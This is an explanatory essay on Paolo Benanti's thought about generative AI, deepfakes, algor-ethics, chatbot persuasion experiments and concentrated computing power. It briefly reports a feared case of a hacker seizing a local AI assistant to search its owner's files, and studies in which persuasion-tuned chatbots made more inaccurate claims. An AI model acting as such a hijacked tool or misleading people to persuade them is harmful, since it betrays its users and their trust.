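# Paolo Benanti on generative AI, deepfakes and democracy

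## Who Paolo Benanti is and the terms he uses

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is an Italian Franciscan friar and moral theologian who works on the ethics of technology. He studied engineering before joining the order and has taught at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome since 2008. He has advised the Vatican, the Italian government and the United Nations on artificial intelligence. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, much of his writing and public speaking has been about generative AI and how it affects public truth and democracy. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large amounts of data.

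Pope Francis named Benanti a consultant to the Pontifical Council for Culture in November 2019 and a full member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, which studies the ethics of medicine and technology, in February 2021. When the UN set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, Benanti became its only Italian member. In January 2024 he became chair of the Italian government's commission on AI and information. The editors of a Brazilian translation of Benanti (2024), an article for the Catholic daily Avvenire, gave both his UN and commission titles that June.

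The UN body ended its work with its final report in September 2024. Benanti's link to the papacy continued after Francis died in April 2025. On 20 September 2026 the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, in *KI-Berater des Papstes*, introduced him as AI adviser to Leo XIV. Kathpress did not mention an Italian post, so it is safer to say that he chaired the commission in 2024 than to assume he still does.

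Benanti rejects the adviser label. In *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, an interview for the magazine of the consulting firm Roland Berger, he told Heuer (2025) that the idea that he advises the Pope is a media misunderstanding. "I'm not someone who whispers into the Pope's ear," he said, describing himself as "only a consultant". He explained that consultants are usually professors whom the Pope appoints to help with certain topics. When the Holy See has a specific question, its consultants write documents and discuss the matter.

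He gave that answer while Francis was pope, but the Vatican's later arrangements are consistent with it. On 12 May 2026 Czerny (2026), the cardinal who heads the Vatican's department for human development, signed the rules of a new commission on AI. The head of each member institution appoints a representative, and one institution at a time coordinates the work for a year. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, in *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), seven bodies, including the Academy for Life, sent people to the first meeting on 17 June. Any influence Benanti has today probably passes through offices like these.

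### How close the papal texts run to his

On 14 June 2024 Francis became the first pope to take part in a G7 summit, and he devoted his address to AI. Beside the interview, Heuer's magazine printed four pairs of quotations to show that Benanti's ideas had entered the speech. Readers can check the quotations against the full text, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024).

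| Subject | Benanti | Francis | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | In dealings between man and machine, it is man who needs protection | People must keep control over a program's choices, because dignity depends on it | The word "dignity", common in Catholic teaching |
| The person | People are changing how they see reality and themselves as moral agents | The West is losing the meaning of "the human person" | A worry, but no wording |
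| Tools | Technology is part of being human: "the techno-human condition" | Toolmaking "speaks of a techno-human condition" | An unusual phrase |
| Ethics | Moral value must become something a machine can calculate: "algor-ethics" | "Algor-ethics" condenses principles into a global platform | A word, used in two senses |

The first two pairs prove almost nothing. The fourth is weaker than it looks in print because the magazine joined sentences from separate paragraphs of the speech and left out the one in which Francis explains what he means by the word. The third is the most interesting, but Benanti is not the only one to use the phrase. Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz published a book called *The Techno-Human Condition* in 2011.

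*The urgency of an algorethics* (Benanti, 2023), which the magazine did not use, provides much better evidence. It is the published version of a talk Benanti gave to an audience of Christians, Jews and Muslims, and the journal accepted it on 21 March 2023, almost fifteen months before the summit. In it he wrote that "it is not possible to separate the history of" humanity from that of its tools. Francis's sentence opens with the same nine words and also ends with the history of tools, but has "men and women" where Benanti has "human beings". The surrounding arguments match too. Both men discuss the theory that humans make tools because nature equipped them badly, and cite the same 1983 Italian edition of the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen for it. Both then reverse the theory, with Benanti attributing toolmaking to a "surplus" in human beings and Francis to their openness to what lies beyond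 them.

Chance does not explain the match. Either Benanti contributed to the passage or somebody who worked on the speech had his writing at hand. We cannot tell which from the match, nor can we tell who wrote the other pages or whether Benanti had any part in what Francis asked of governments, such as a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The match also concerns the official text more than the event, because Francis read out only part of the text due to time limits, the USCCB reported in *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*.

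Benanti has not claimed to have written the pope's speech. In the week of the summit, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying "The pope is not an engineer" and reported his view that the pope was concerned about the social side of AI. The day after the speech, in Avvenire, Benanti presented it as continuous with the whole pontificate, back to Francis's early concern for migrants at Lampedusa. These remarks don't rule out that he wrote the speech, since a discreet ghostwriter would have said the same.

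### Language models, image generators and deepfakes

A language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a generative AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It uses these numbers to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of Italy is", the token "Rome" might get a probability of 0.96 and "Milan" 0.01 (the figures are invented). The model picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

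The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Further training then favours answers that people or other programs rate highly. Predicting the next token does not in itself involve checking a claim against the world, so a model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

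In the G7 text, Francis instead wrote that generative AI "searches big data for information and puts it together" in the required style. That is wrong about the basic mechanism. A language model keeps only the numbers adjusted during training, not a library of text it can search. Many chatbots can also search the web, but they use an added tool to do it. Francis also feared that such systems treat a claim as more valid the more often they find it repeated. That worry still holds, because training does tend to make a claim more probable when thousands of pages repeat it, whether or not it is true.

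Many image generators work by removing noise, or random speckle. Developers take captioned pictures, add noise step by step, and train a network to estimate the added noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts its estimate, using the user's words to guide each step toward an image that matches them.

Such tools make deepfakes easy to produce. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that falsely seems to show a real person or event. A famous example is the picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent, and disinformation is false content that someone spreads in order to deceive. If someone forges a recording of a candidate and posts it to deceive voters, that is disinformation. A voter who believes the recording and shares it is spreading misinformation. A language model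 that generates a nonexistent court ruling also produces misinformation, even though nobody intended to deceive.

Benanti calls a machine an "oracle" when people trust its answers without being able to see how it reached them. He told Heuer that modern knowledge is divided into separate disciplines, whereas an AI's answer mixes everything together and the user has to take it on trust.

### Algor-ethics

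Benanti's best-known coinage is algor-ethics, which means putting moral values into a form that a machine can calculate with, so that they limit what it does. *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, from the University of Notre Dame's learning platform ThinkND, dates the development of the term to 2018. In the passage printed beside the Heuer interview, Benanti argues that only human beings can perceive that something has moral value, while a machine works on numerical values, so somebody has to translate a moral value before it can affect what the machine does. In his view, algor-ethics begins once that translation succeeds.

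In a book presented by the Swiss technical university EPFL (2020), two of its computer scientists, Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, also wanted ethical questions about algorithms restated in computational terms.

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Benanti. A platform ranks video clips by the chance that a user will watch them to the end. Its managers wish to honour a moral value: nobody should deceive voters about what a candidate said. The ranking program cannot perceive deception, but a detector can estimate the probability that a clip is an unlabelled deepfake. So the engineers write:

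score = chance of watching − *w* × chance of an unlabelled deepfake

The number *w* sets how heavily the program weighs deception against interest. Clip A has a 0.80 chance of holding the viewer and a 0.30 chance of being a deepfake. For clip B, the chances are 0.50 and 0.02. If *w* is 0, clip A leads by 0.80 to 0.50. If *w* is 2, clip A's score drops to 0.20 and clip B's only to 0.46, so the program puts B first. A moral value now changes what the machine does, as Benanti asks.

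Other people use "algorethics" more loosely. ThinkND's *Algorethics* describes a field of study concerned with transparency, accountability and bias in data. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that the word meant "ethics for algorithms", according to the Rome Call for AI Ethics in *Algorethics at the UN* (2023). Francis uses it for the "ethical moderation" of algorithms and AI programs, and also for a set of principles that religions, international organizations and large companies can all support. Benanti's narrow sense demands more because it requires somebody to write down a number, while a company can endorse the wider senses without changing any code.

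But someone has to choose *w*. At 0.5, clip A wins again, by 0.65 to 0.49. Any value below about 1.07 favours A and any value above it favours B, and engineering can't determine which is right. The formula also doesn't determine whether an obvious parody should count as deception, or how many genuine recordings the platform may bury because the detector misjudged them.

In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, presses this point against recommender systems, the kind of program in the example. He considers algor-ethics necessary but inadequate. Aligning a system with human values requires a clear moral target, and he cites research in which those values varied significantly between societies. Involving more people in the design process makes it more inclusive but doesn't settle how to rank conflicting values. He also objects that, whatever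 the choice of *w*, such programs reduce a person to a profile of past behaviour, and companies that depend on users' attention have little reason to adopt safeguards that would reduce it.

Answers to the question of whose values count vary in quality. Machidon reports one from Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, who proposes looking for values that people broadly endorse and that stay politically stable, rather than for the one true morality. Machidon objects that cultures understand fairness differently, so AI systems would behave differently from place to place. That may be less of a defect than he thinks, since election law also differs from country to country.

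Francis answered at the G7 that people who cannot agree on a single set of values can still find shared principles for settling dilemmas. This helps little in the example, because everyone involved could accept transparency and impartiality and still disagree about *w*.

A better defence is that declining to pick a number is still a choice. If a platform's managers have never thought about deepfakes, they have in effect set *w* to 0 without telling anyone. Once the number is explicit and public, a court or a parliament can dispute it. On this view, algor-ethics can reveal where somebody has made a choice without settling whose values should win.

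Benanti conceded much of the criticism early on. In the 2023 talk, he argued that an engineers' ethic that only checks standards is not enough, because careful design does not make a weapon less dangerous and knowing how a brake works does not tell the driver where to go. Church voices made the same argument in 2026. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, who heads the Pontifical Academy of Theology, expected Leo XIV to show that an ethical code for AI falls short, as Catholic News Service reported in *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). Leo wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it", as quoted by the Australian Institute of International Affairs in *The Canberra Monologues*. *Il Papa unico oppositore della tecnocrazia digitale* (2026), an opinion piece in the Italian daily il Giornale,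 put it more sharply, saying that Leo wants to take away the algorithm's right to govern rather than ask it to behave well. That September, Benanti feared the people in charge, not artificial intelligence, according to Kathpress.

### Benanti's statements by date

Language models changed a great deal over the period these statements cover, so it matters when he made each one.

- **March 2023:** acceptance date of *The urgency of an algorethics*, the talk to the three faiths.
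- **12 June 2024:** remarks in Fortune on Francis's interest in AI, just before the G7 summit.
- **15 June 2024:** Benanti's article in Avvenire on the G7 speech.
- **17 February 2025:** publication of the interview with Heuer, who had conducted it some time earlier.
- **14 September 2026:** a piece on quotidiano.net about technology companies more powerful than states, which an Italian news aggregator picked up in Zazoom's *Padre Benanti* (2026).
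- **20 September 2026:** Kathpress' report of his interview with the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag on limiting the power of new technologies.
- **14 October 2026:** a warning, which ABC News in Australia reported, that the country's copyright changes risk a "new form of colonialism".

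## What language models and deepfakes do to belief

Benanti thinks generative AI threatens belief because language models tempt people to hand over their judgement to a machine, and convincing fakes leave people unsure which sources to trust. He argues for each claim separately, and one has better evidence than the other.

### The oracle argument

Benanti gave the fullest version of his argument about language models to Heuer. It runs roughly as follows:

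1. Culture arises out of language. Anyone who can "hack" language can therefore hack culture, knowledge and people's core beliefs.
2. Speech, writing and print each changed how one generation hands its knowledge to the next. "Computed language" is the latest such change.
3. Modern scholars keep knowledge in separate disciplines, whereas a language model's answer mixes everything together.
4. The user has to take the mixture on trust.
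5. People who follow answers they cannot understand are treating the machine as an oracle, and they let it decide for them.

Benanti told POLITICO, apparently in early 2024, that some people treat AIs "like idols, like oracles, like demigods" and risk delegating critical thinking and decisions to them. Newstex's *Balancing AI and human values* quotes the remark.

The third step needs more support, because encyclopedias and newspapers also mix fields of knowledge and nobody calls them oracles. But each discipline has its own way of checking claims. A reader can check a court ruling in the law reports and a drug's side effects in the clinical trials. When someone asks a chatbot about compensation for those side effects, the answer combines law, medicine and statistics in the same tone, and the reader may not notice which sentence needs which check. Benanti doesn't say this explicitly, but it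 is the version of his point most worth defending.

The fourth step goes too far as it stands. At a Vatican conference in June 2024, Benanti called for "opening the black box" so that users can learn what drives a system's behaviour, according to Catholic News Service's *AI* (2024). Most users don't know how a model arrives at an answer, but they can still find out whether the answer is right, at least when the question is easy to check. They can confirm in an atlas that Rome is the capital of Italy without understanding token probabilities. Opacity is more of a problem when users can't check the answer themselves, such as when they ask what a 900-page bill would do. Even then, opacity alone doesn't make a model an oracle. Patients can't follow most of a doctor's reasoning either, but doctors are accountable because they can lose their licences.

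Benanti doesn't think the fifth step is inevitable. If people come to worship machines, he told Heuer, it will be "because we didn't educate the public enough". His argument is therefore a warning about how people use language models rather than a proof about the models themselves.

### Turing machines and consciousness

People may defer to a chatbot more readily if they feel that it is conscious. When Heuer asked whether AI systems could be conscious, Benanti drew on his engineering background and said that a Turing machine can solve only certain problems, and proof of consciousness isn't one of them. He said today's systems "may fool us into believing they are conscious, but not more".

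A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. It cannot solve some problems. The best known is the halting problem. No single program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

Benanti is right about the limits, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them. The halting problem means that no program can decide in every case whether a program halts, yet many programs do halt. Likewise, a system might be conscious even if no computer could prove it. The argument would also rule out human consciousness, since nobody has a program that proves human beings are conscious. Moreover, Turing's results apply only to questions stated exactly enough for a machine to process, and nobody has yet stated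 the question of consciousness that exactly.

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of inner life. A model can reproduce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything, so its fluent talk of feelings is weak evidence that it has them. This supports the "may fool us" part of Benanti's claim, but the "not more" part needs a separate argument, for instance that consciousness requires a living body or a soul, and he didn't offer Heuer one. He did say that the effects of AI on jobs, equality, energy and water were more urgent. The oracle argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, because people can defer to a machine that they know isn't conscious.

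### Trust in sources

Benanti (2023) made the argument about fakes earlier, in Avvenire on 25 May. He based it on the fact that human beings cannot live by instinct alone. They need to know the world but can't know all of it at first hand. Most of their knowledge comes from books, images and other people's accounts, and they accept it because they consider the source reliable.

Benanti also pointed to two recent changes: anyone could now use AI to show people things that do not exist, and Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought, was selling its blue tick for eight dollars a month. The company had previously given the tick free to sources it considered notable and trustworthy. In his view, the two changes together revived the question of what we should believe, which people in postmodern culture thought they had dissolved.

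One of Benanti's three cases was a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that went viral in March 2023. It was made with the image generator Midjourney, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that it drew millions of views before its origin became known. Neither Benanti nor the newspaper says that its maker wanted to deceive anyone, and it looks like a joke. The case shows that a realistic image can fool people who have no reason to check it. But nobody loses anything by being wrong about the pope's coat, so the case is weak evidence of how people would treat a picture that mattered.

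The Eli Lilly case came earlier, in November 2022. Someone opened a Twitter account under a name close to the drug company's, paid eight dollars for a blue tick and announced in one sentence that insulin was now free. This required no AI. Eli Lilly had to apologize for the misleading message. The impersonator evidently wanted readers to mistake the account for the real one, at least for a moment, though perhaps as a prank or a protest.

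The fake explosion at the Pentagon combined both changes. It happened on Monday 22 May 2023, though Benanti dated it to a Tuesday. Saliba (2023) reported in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion go viral* that a verified account calling itself a news organization posted a picture of smoke beside a white building at about 8:42 that morning. The caption got the Pentagon's location wrong. Benanti wrote that other accounts with paid ticks, including the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, spread the picture. Whoever first presented it as news probably meant to deceive, but those who passed it on may have believed it. Benanti noted that nobody knew whether someone had used the fake to profit from falling shares.

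Benanti called the result a "flash crash", which is too strong. The fact-checking site Snopes cited a fall of 0.26% four minutes after one prominent user shared the claim, and said only that the picture may have caused it. A $10,000 investment would have briefly lost $26. Benanti also reported that the S&P 500 quickly recovered once word spread that the picture was fake. The county fire department had denied the explosion on Twitter, from an account with a special label for government bodies. People found a source to believe through that label, which the public couldn't buy.

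Benanti gives AI and the paid verification tick equal weight, but the tick seems to have mattered more in his own cases. The Eli Lilly hoax worked without a fake image, and the Pentagon picture, which showed a building in the wrong place, might not have spread without accounts that looked official.

In a January 2024 message on communications, Pope Francis wrote that "I too have been an object" of deepfake images, and he warned about audio that makes people seem to say things they never said. Benanti told Heuer that Francis worried less about himself than about the effect on people.

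Leo XIV became a target of fake videos within weeks of his election in May 2025. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined three claims about him. In a 36-minute YouTube video, Leo seemed to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Its makers altered his lip movements in footage of a papal audience to fit AI-generated audio. They admitted that the video was fiction only at the end of a long description, which does little to excuse it. In another clip, Leo seemed to attack Donald Trump's immigration policies, but in the original footage he was speaking Italian and didn't mention Trump.

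The third claim was made without AI. A post on X with more than 12 million views used real footage of Leo walking past a rainbow flag and said that he had deliberately ignored a symbol of gay rights. In fact, he had turned away before the flag came into view, and it was an Italian peace flag with the word "pace" on it. DW could expose all three claims because the original recordings were available, and it pointed readers to the Vatican's website for the pope's actual words. That is close to Benanti's advice in Avvenire, where he cited the First Letter of Peter and wrote that belief should not be blind and that believers should be able to give reasons for it.

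### Did the fakes decide elections?

Many observers expected generative AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) looked back at those elections. The essay's Spanish translation, *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), describes chatbots posing as politicians, fake intimate images of women candidates, sham newspapers, and videos in which dead leaders endorsed living politicians. Yet by January 2025 it was hard to say whether any of this had had much effect. Jackson and Woolley urged people to focus on longer-term dangers, including the decline of trustworthy sources of information.

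*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues more firmly that commentators had overestimated AI's influence on election results and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. The International Panel on the Information Environment found just 215 instances of deceptive electoral deepfakes across 50 countries, about four per country, as cited in CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. In another collection of 78 political uses of AI, reviewers found no intent to deceive in 39. Such counts leave out undetected cases and don't show how many people saw each fake, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a large number of fakes swayed voters.

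None of this refutes Benanti, because he makes no claim about elections in his Avvenire article. His argument depends only on fakes weakening trust, which they can do without changing any votes. A politician caught on a genuine recording could call it a fake, and voters who have seen enough fakes might believe him. Simon takes a similar view in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*. He thinks AI is unlikely to shape election results much in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions.

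But if election results can't count against the argument, some other evidence must be able to. Benanti's cases show that people fell for particular fakes, but they don't show that people trusted genuine sources less afterwards. After the Pentagon hoax, a genuine source quickly settled the matter. A study showing that people start to reject true reports after encountering many fakes would be better evidence.

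### What chatbots do to opinions

The largest recent comparison of chatbots with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

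| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters lost to the AI even though they had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The likely reason is that the AI wrote much more. It produced 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

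This is some evidence against part of the oracle argument, because if people gave a machine's words special authority, the slowed-down AI should have kept some advantage. The test isn't perfect, since participants rated the slower AI as more humanlike and some may not have treated it as a machine. But people seem to have been persuaded by the number of checkable claims, whether the persuader was human or AI, and the AI at full speed could give more of them than any human could type.

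The results support Benanti on whether people can judge those reasons. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that pushing a model to persuade can make it less accurate. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. When they told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to use invented information made it no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product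 of making so many claims. The study also found that a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, which suggests why Benanti might worry more about chatbots than about fake posts.

David Rand and colleagues studied something closer to a vote than agreement with a policy. They had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part, and that support for the candidate the chatbot argued for rose by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025), Benanti raised the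 idea that people may have a "cognitive right" to know when a machine tends to influence their behaviour. Such knowledge may be worth having for its own sake, but it didn't prevent the chatbots from shifting these voters' support.

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decay wouldn't matter to a campaign that reached voters the week before an election, but it matters a good deal for Benanti's larger claim that AI could change a culture's core beliefs. One conversation has little lasting effect, and these experiments don't show what years of daily conversations would do. People outside a paid survey may also not want to discuss policy with a machine for 14 minutes.

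### From fakes to judgement

By 2026 Benanti was worrying less about false content. On 13 June he and Sebastiano Maffettone, a philosopher at Luiss University in Rome, published an essay in the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The English version, *The Colonization of Judgment*, argues that technological revolutions change what counts as credible knowledge, and that deciding what counts is a form of political power. Much of the essay is about the technology executives who Benanti and Maffettone think want that power. The part about belief draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt for the idea that people can lose the ability to judge without anyone forcing them, when data processing quietly replaces deliberation.

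They call this "algorithmic banality". The system is indifferent to thinking rather than wicked, and it keeps producing answers where people need to learn to ask questions. They want to protect a person's capacity to question himself and to stay uncertain for a while before reaching a conclusion. They consider this capacity the core of democratic life.

The shift is one of emphasis, since Benanti was already warning of "new oracles" at the end of the Avvenire article, but it changes what would count as a solution. In 2023 he was asking which sources deserve belief, and a chatbot that never made a mistake would largely answer that question. Fact-checkers and honest badges can't help with the problem he describes in 2026, and such a chatbot would make it worse, because people would have even less reason to think for themselves.

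The newer claim is also harder to test, and Benanti and Maffettone offer no data for it. The persuasion experiments measured what people concluded, not whether they could still reason their way to a conclusion. If anything, the participants seemed to be deliberating, since they typed replies, heard arguments and changed their minds, sometimes because of false claims. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow regular chatbot users over a long period and see whether they get worse at asking their own questions.

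## Computing power in few hands and what it means for democracy

If machines can shape what people believe, it matters who controls them. Benanti uses the term "computational power" for the power over people that comes from controlling computers, software and data. In a passage that Gaggi (2026) quotes in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, a Corriere della Sera review, Benanti contrasts it with the visible power of monarchs and states. Computational power is hidden in networks and algorithms, and it can shape opinions, habits and even a person's identity.

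Benanti uses the term "computational democracy" for a democracy whose public life runs through computers and networks. In Avvenire on 5 July, Benanti (2024) argued that the smartphone has come between people and most of what they do each day, turning those acts into digital transactions. If people now act in public through digital means, he argued, their rights and powers as citizens have become computational too. He didn't think this was all bad, since the same technology can bring more people into public decisions. The term fits campaigning better than voting, because Italians follow and argue about campaigns on their phones but still mark paper ballots with a pencil.

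In Benanti's 2024 writings, "computational power" can mean power over people as well as processing capacity, the engineer's sense. A small company that sets the rules of a popular app may have much more power over people than a weather service with a huge computer. Capacity becomes power over people when they depend on it and can't easily get it elsewhere. Benanti's history of computing is most useful as an account of how that dependence arose.

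### From the mainframe to the cloud

In the conclusions of *Il crollo di Babele* ("The Collapse of Babel"), Benanti (2024) describes computing as spreading out from a few centres and then returning to them. Avvenire published this part of the conclusions on 21 November, the day the book went on sale.

The first computers were used in the Second World War. Transistors and then integrated circuits made later machines smaller and cheaper, but in the 1950s and 1960s computing was still confined to mainframes, the large cabinets that held processors and memory. In the 1970s the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, let individuals own computers. Benanti thinks culture mattered as much as engineering. The makers of personal computers and the internet inherited the Californian counterculture's contempt for central authority. He also describes a colder tradition,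 centred on Seattle, Microsoft's home city, which valued technology partly as a way to gain personal power.

By the end of the 2000s the smartphone had put a computer in people's pockets, but it made them less independent because it needs a network to work. AI services reduce that independence further. Phone users can hardly tell what runs on the device and what runs in the cloud (a company's remote data centres). Benanti fears that as personal computing moves there, computational democracy will collapse into an "oligarchy of the cloud".

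Computing began returning to the centre earlier than this account suggests. Search engines and webmail were running on companies' servers before most people had a smartphone, so AI has strengthened an existing trend. Benanti's July article also describes a move in the other direction, with language models running locally as part of a computer's operating system. He worried that a hacker could take control of such an "electronic butler", which carries out spoken or written commands, and have it search the owner's files for compromising material. Running AI locally would reduce dependence on companies' servers, but this danger would remain.

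### The Arab Spring and the Capitol

The high point in Benanti's story is the Arab Spring of 2011, which persuaded many people that digital networks would spread liberal democracy. Its low point came on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Avvenire's introduction to the book attributes the change to the large platforms, which in the intervening years came to need users' data to make money.

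Benanti describes several ways platforms contributed to the attack on the Capitol. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube carried false claims about the 2020 election. Trump used social media to reach his supporters without going through journalists. On the smaller sites Gab and Parler, supporters exchanged advice on how to avoid the police and which tools would force open the building's doors. During the attack, live posts encouraged more violence.

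An obvious objection is that platforms were only one cause of the attack. People in many countries used Facebook and Twitter without storming a parliament, and in Washington a defeated president was telling his supporters that he had won. Benanti himself reports that a House committee found Trump chiefly responsible, which supports the objection. That finding is compatible with his claim that platforms played a crucial role. But the attack is then a poor symbol of how platforms affect democracy in general, as was the Arab Spring, which stood for their benefits. The attack also has little to do with concentration, because the practical planning he describes took place on two minor sites.

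The events that followed support his argument better. Several platforms suspended Trump's accounts while he was still president, which Benanti mentions mainly because it caused a dispute about censorship. Within days Amazon also stopped hosting Parler on its cloud servers, and the site went offline. No court had ordered either step. Someone who thinks both decisions were right can still be alarmed that a few executives could make them. But Parler found another host some weeks later, so Amazon's power over it was large but not complete.

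### Who controls a phone

In September 2026 Benanti used the example of a phone to explain this kind of control. A buyer who pays 1,000 to 1,500 euros for a phone owns the hardware but has only a licence for the software, he told Welt am Sonntag in the interview that Kathpress reported. The company that sold the phone still owns the software, so it can make the buyer use the phone the way the company wants. He said users have "absolutely no influence" on this.

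That last claim is too strong. Buyers can choose another brand, owners of some Android phones can install a different operating system, and European law has made Apple allow rival app stores. But the main point is sound, because an update can change what a phone does long after someone has bought it, and refusing the update usually means giving up security fixes.

The example carries over to AI services only in part, as a comparison shows.

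| | Phone | Chatbot subscription | Downloaded model on one's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has | The device and a software licence | Access to a model on the company's servers | A copy of the model, under a licence |
| What the company can do later | Change the software or end support | Change, limit or withdraw the model | Stop releasing new versions |
| Cost of leaving | The price of another phone | Often small, until work depends on the service | The price of suitable hardware |

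A chatbot subscriber has less than a phone owner, because there is no device to keep if the company withdraws the model. But the subscriber can switch to another chatbot the same afternoon, without having already spent money on a device. Switching is harder for a hospital or ministry that has built its procedures around one company's model. Benanti's example therefore works better for institutions that depend on an AI service than for people who chat with one occasionally.

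### Democratisation, decentralisation and free expression

Benanti (2026) argued that part of the technology industry uses the vocabulary of democracy to escape democratic control. He discussed three terms in the article, *Tre nodi da considerare tra emancipazione digitale e difesa dei diritti*, which appeared in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore on 6 May 2026.

"Democratisation" used to mean progress towards more representative government, with sound institutions and secure civil rights. Benanti wrote that it now means making something such as journalism or finance widely available without asking what makes it reliable. If journalism loses its professional gatekeepers, the public gets more propaganda rather than freer information.

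In Benanti's view, "decentralisation" usually moves power away from public supervision and towards companies, software developers and the "miners" who run cryptocurrency networks. Although the word sounds like the opposite of authoritarian rule, he asked what kind of power its supporters want to distribute, to whom, and how the new holders will answer for it.

His third term is free expression. In constitutional law, it prevents governments from censoring. Benanti argued that technology companies have turned it into a principle to use against anyone who wants to regulate the digital world, including elected parliaments. The slogan "code is speech" is then used to protect a company's conduct as if it were a citizen's opinion. People who think they are defending their own freedom end up giving more power to companies that already dominate.

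The argument about decentralisation is the strongest because it raises a question that supporters of decentralisation should be able to answer. The argument about speech omits a case that counts against it. In the 1990s the American mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that code was speech to challenge export rules that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program, and a federal judge agreed with him in 1996. Bernstein was an individual using a constitutional right against his government, which is the use Benanti approves of. Benanti had also used "democratisation" in its newer sense himself, writing in *Il crollo di Babele* that the microprocessor "democratised" computing power by making it widely available.

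He also called the whole vocabulary a vehicle for radical-right ideology, but didn't quote anyone who uses it that way. People of many political views favour free software and strong encryption, and he could have argued about accountability without assuming bad motives.

The article's only statistic is Benanti's claim that a thousand wallet addresses today control 40% of Bitcoin, which he called a far greater concentration than in traditional financial markets. He gave no source, and no figure for those markets. The number resembles one in a December 2017 Bloomberg headline about the 1,000 people who owned 40% of the market. If he took it from there, it was more than eight years old when he used it. The headline also referred to people, while Benanti referred to addresses. One person can have hundreds of addresses, and an exchange can keep thousands of customers' coins at a single address.

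In 2021, the economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar tried to correct for this. They estimated that the 1,000 largest individual investors held about 3 million bitcoins at the end of 2020, roughly a sixth of the supply. The 40% figure is unreliable, but Benanti could have used their estimate to make the same point, that a currency promising freedom from elites does not deliver it when so few people hold so much of it.

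### *La nuova logica del dominio*

Benanti developed the wider argument in *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination"). Editori Laterza's *Spring 2026 Rights Guide* (2026) lists the book for April 2026 under the English title *Algocracy*, and a review was in print by 12 April.

The publisher's summary describes an algocracy as a regime in which calculation moves from predicting reality to prescribing it. For example, a video platform's program might predict that a user will watch angry political clips and therefore show more of them. The user watches what is on offer, and the program counts this as confirmation, even though it has helped to form the taste it was estimating. No law or police officer is involved. *Consigli di lettura*, a magazine's reading list from April 2026, similarly describes computational power as working through persuasion, prediction and control rather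 than decrees and armies.

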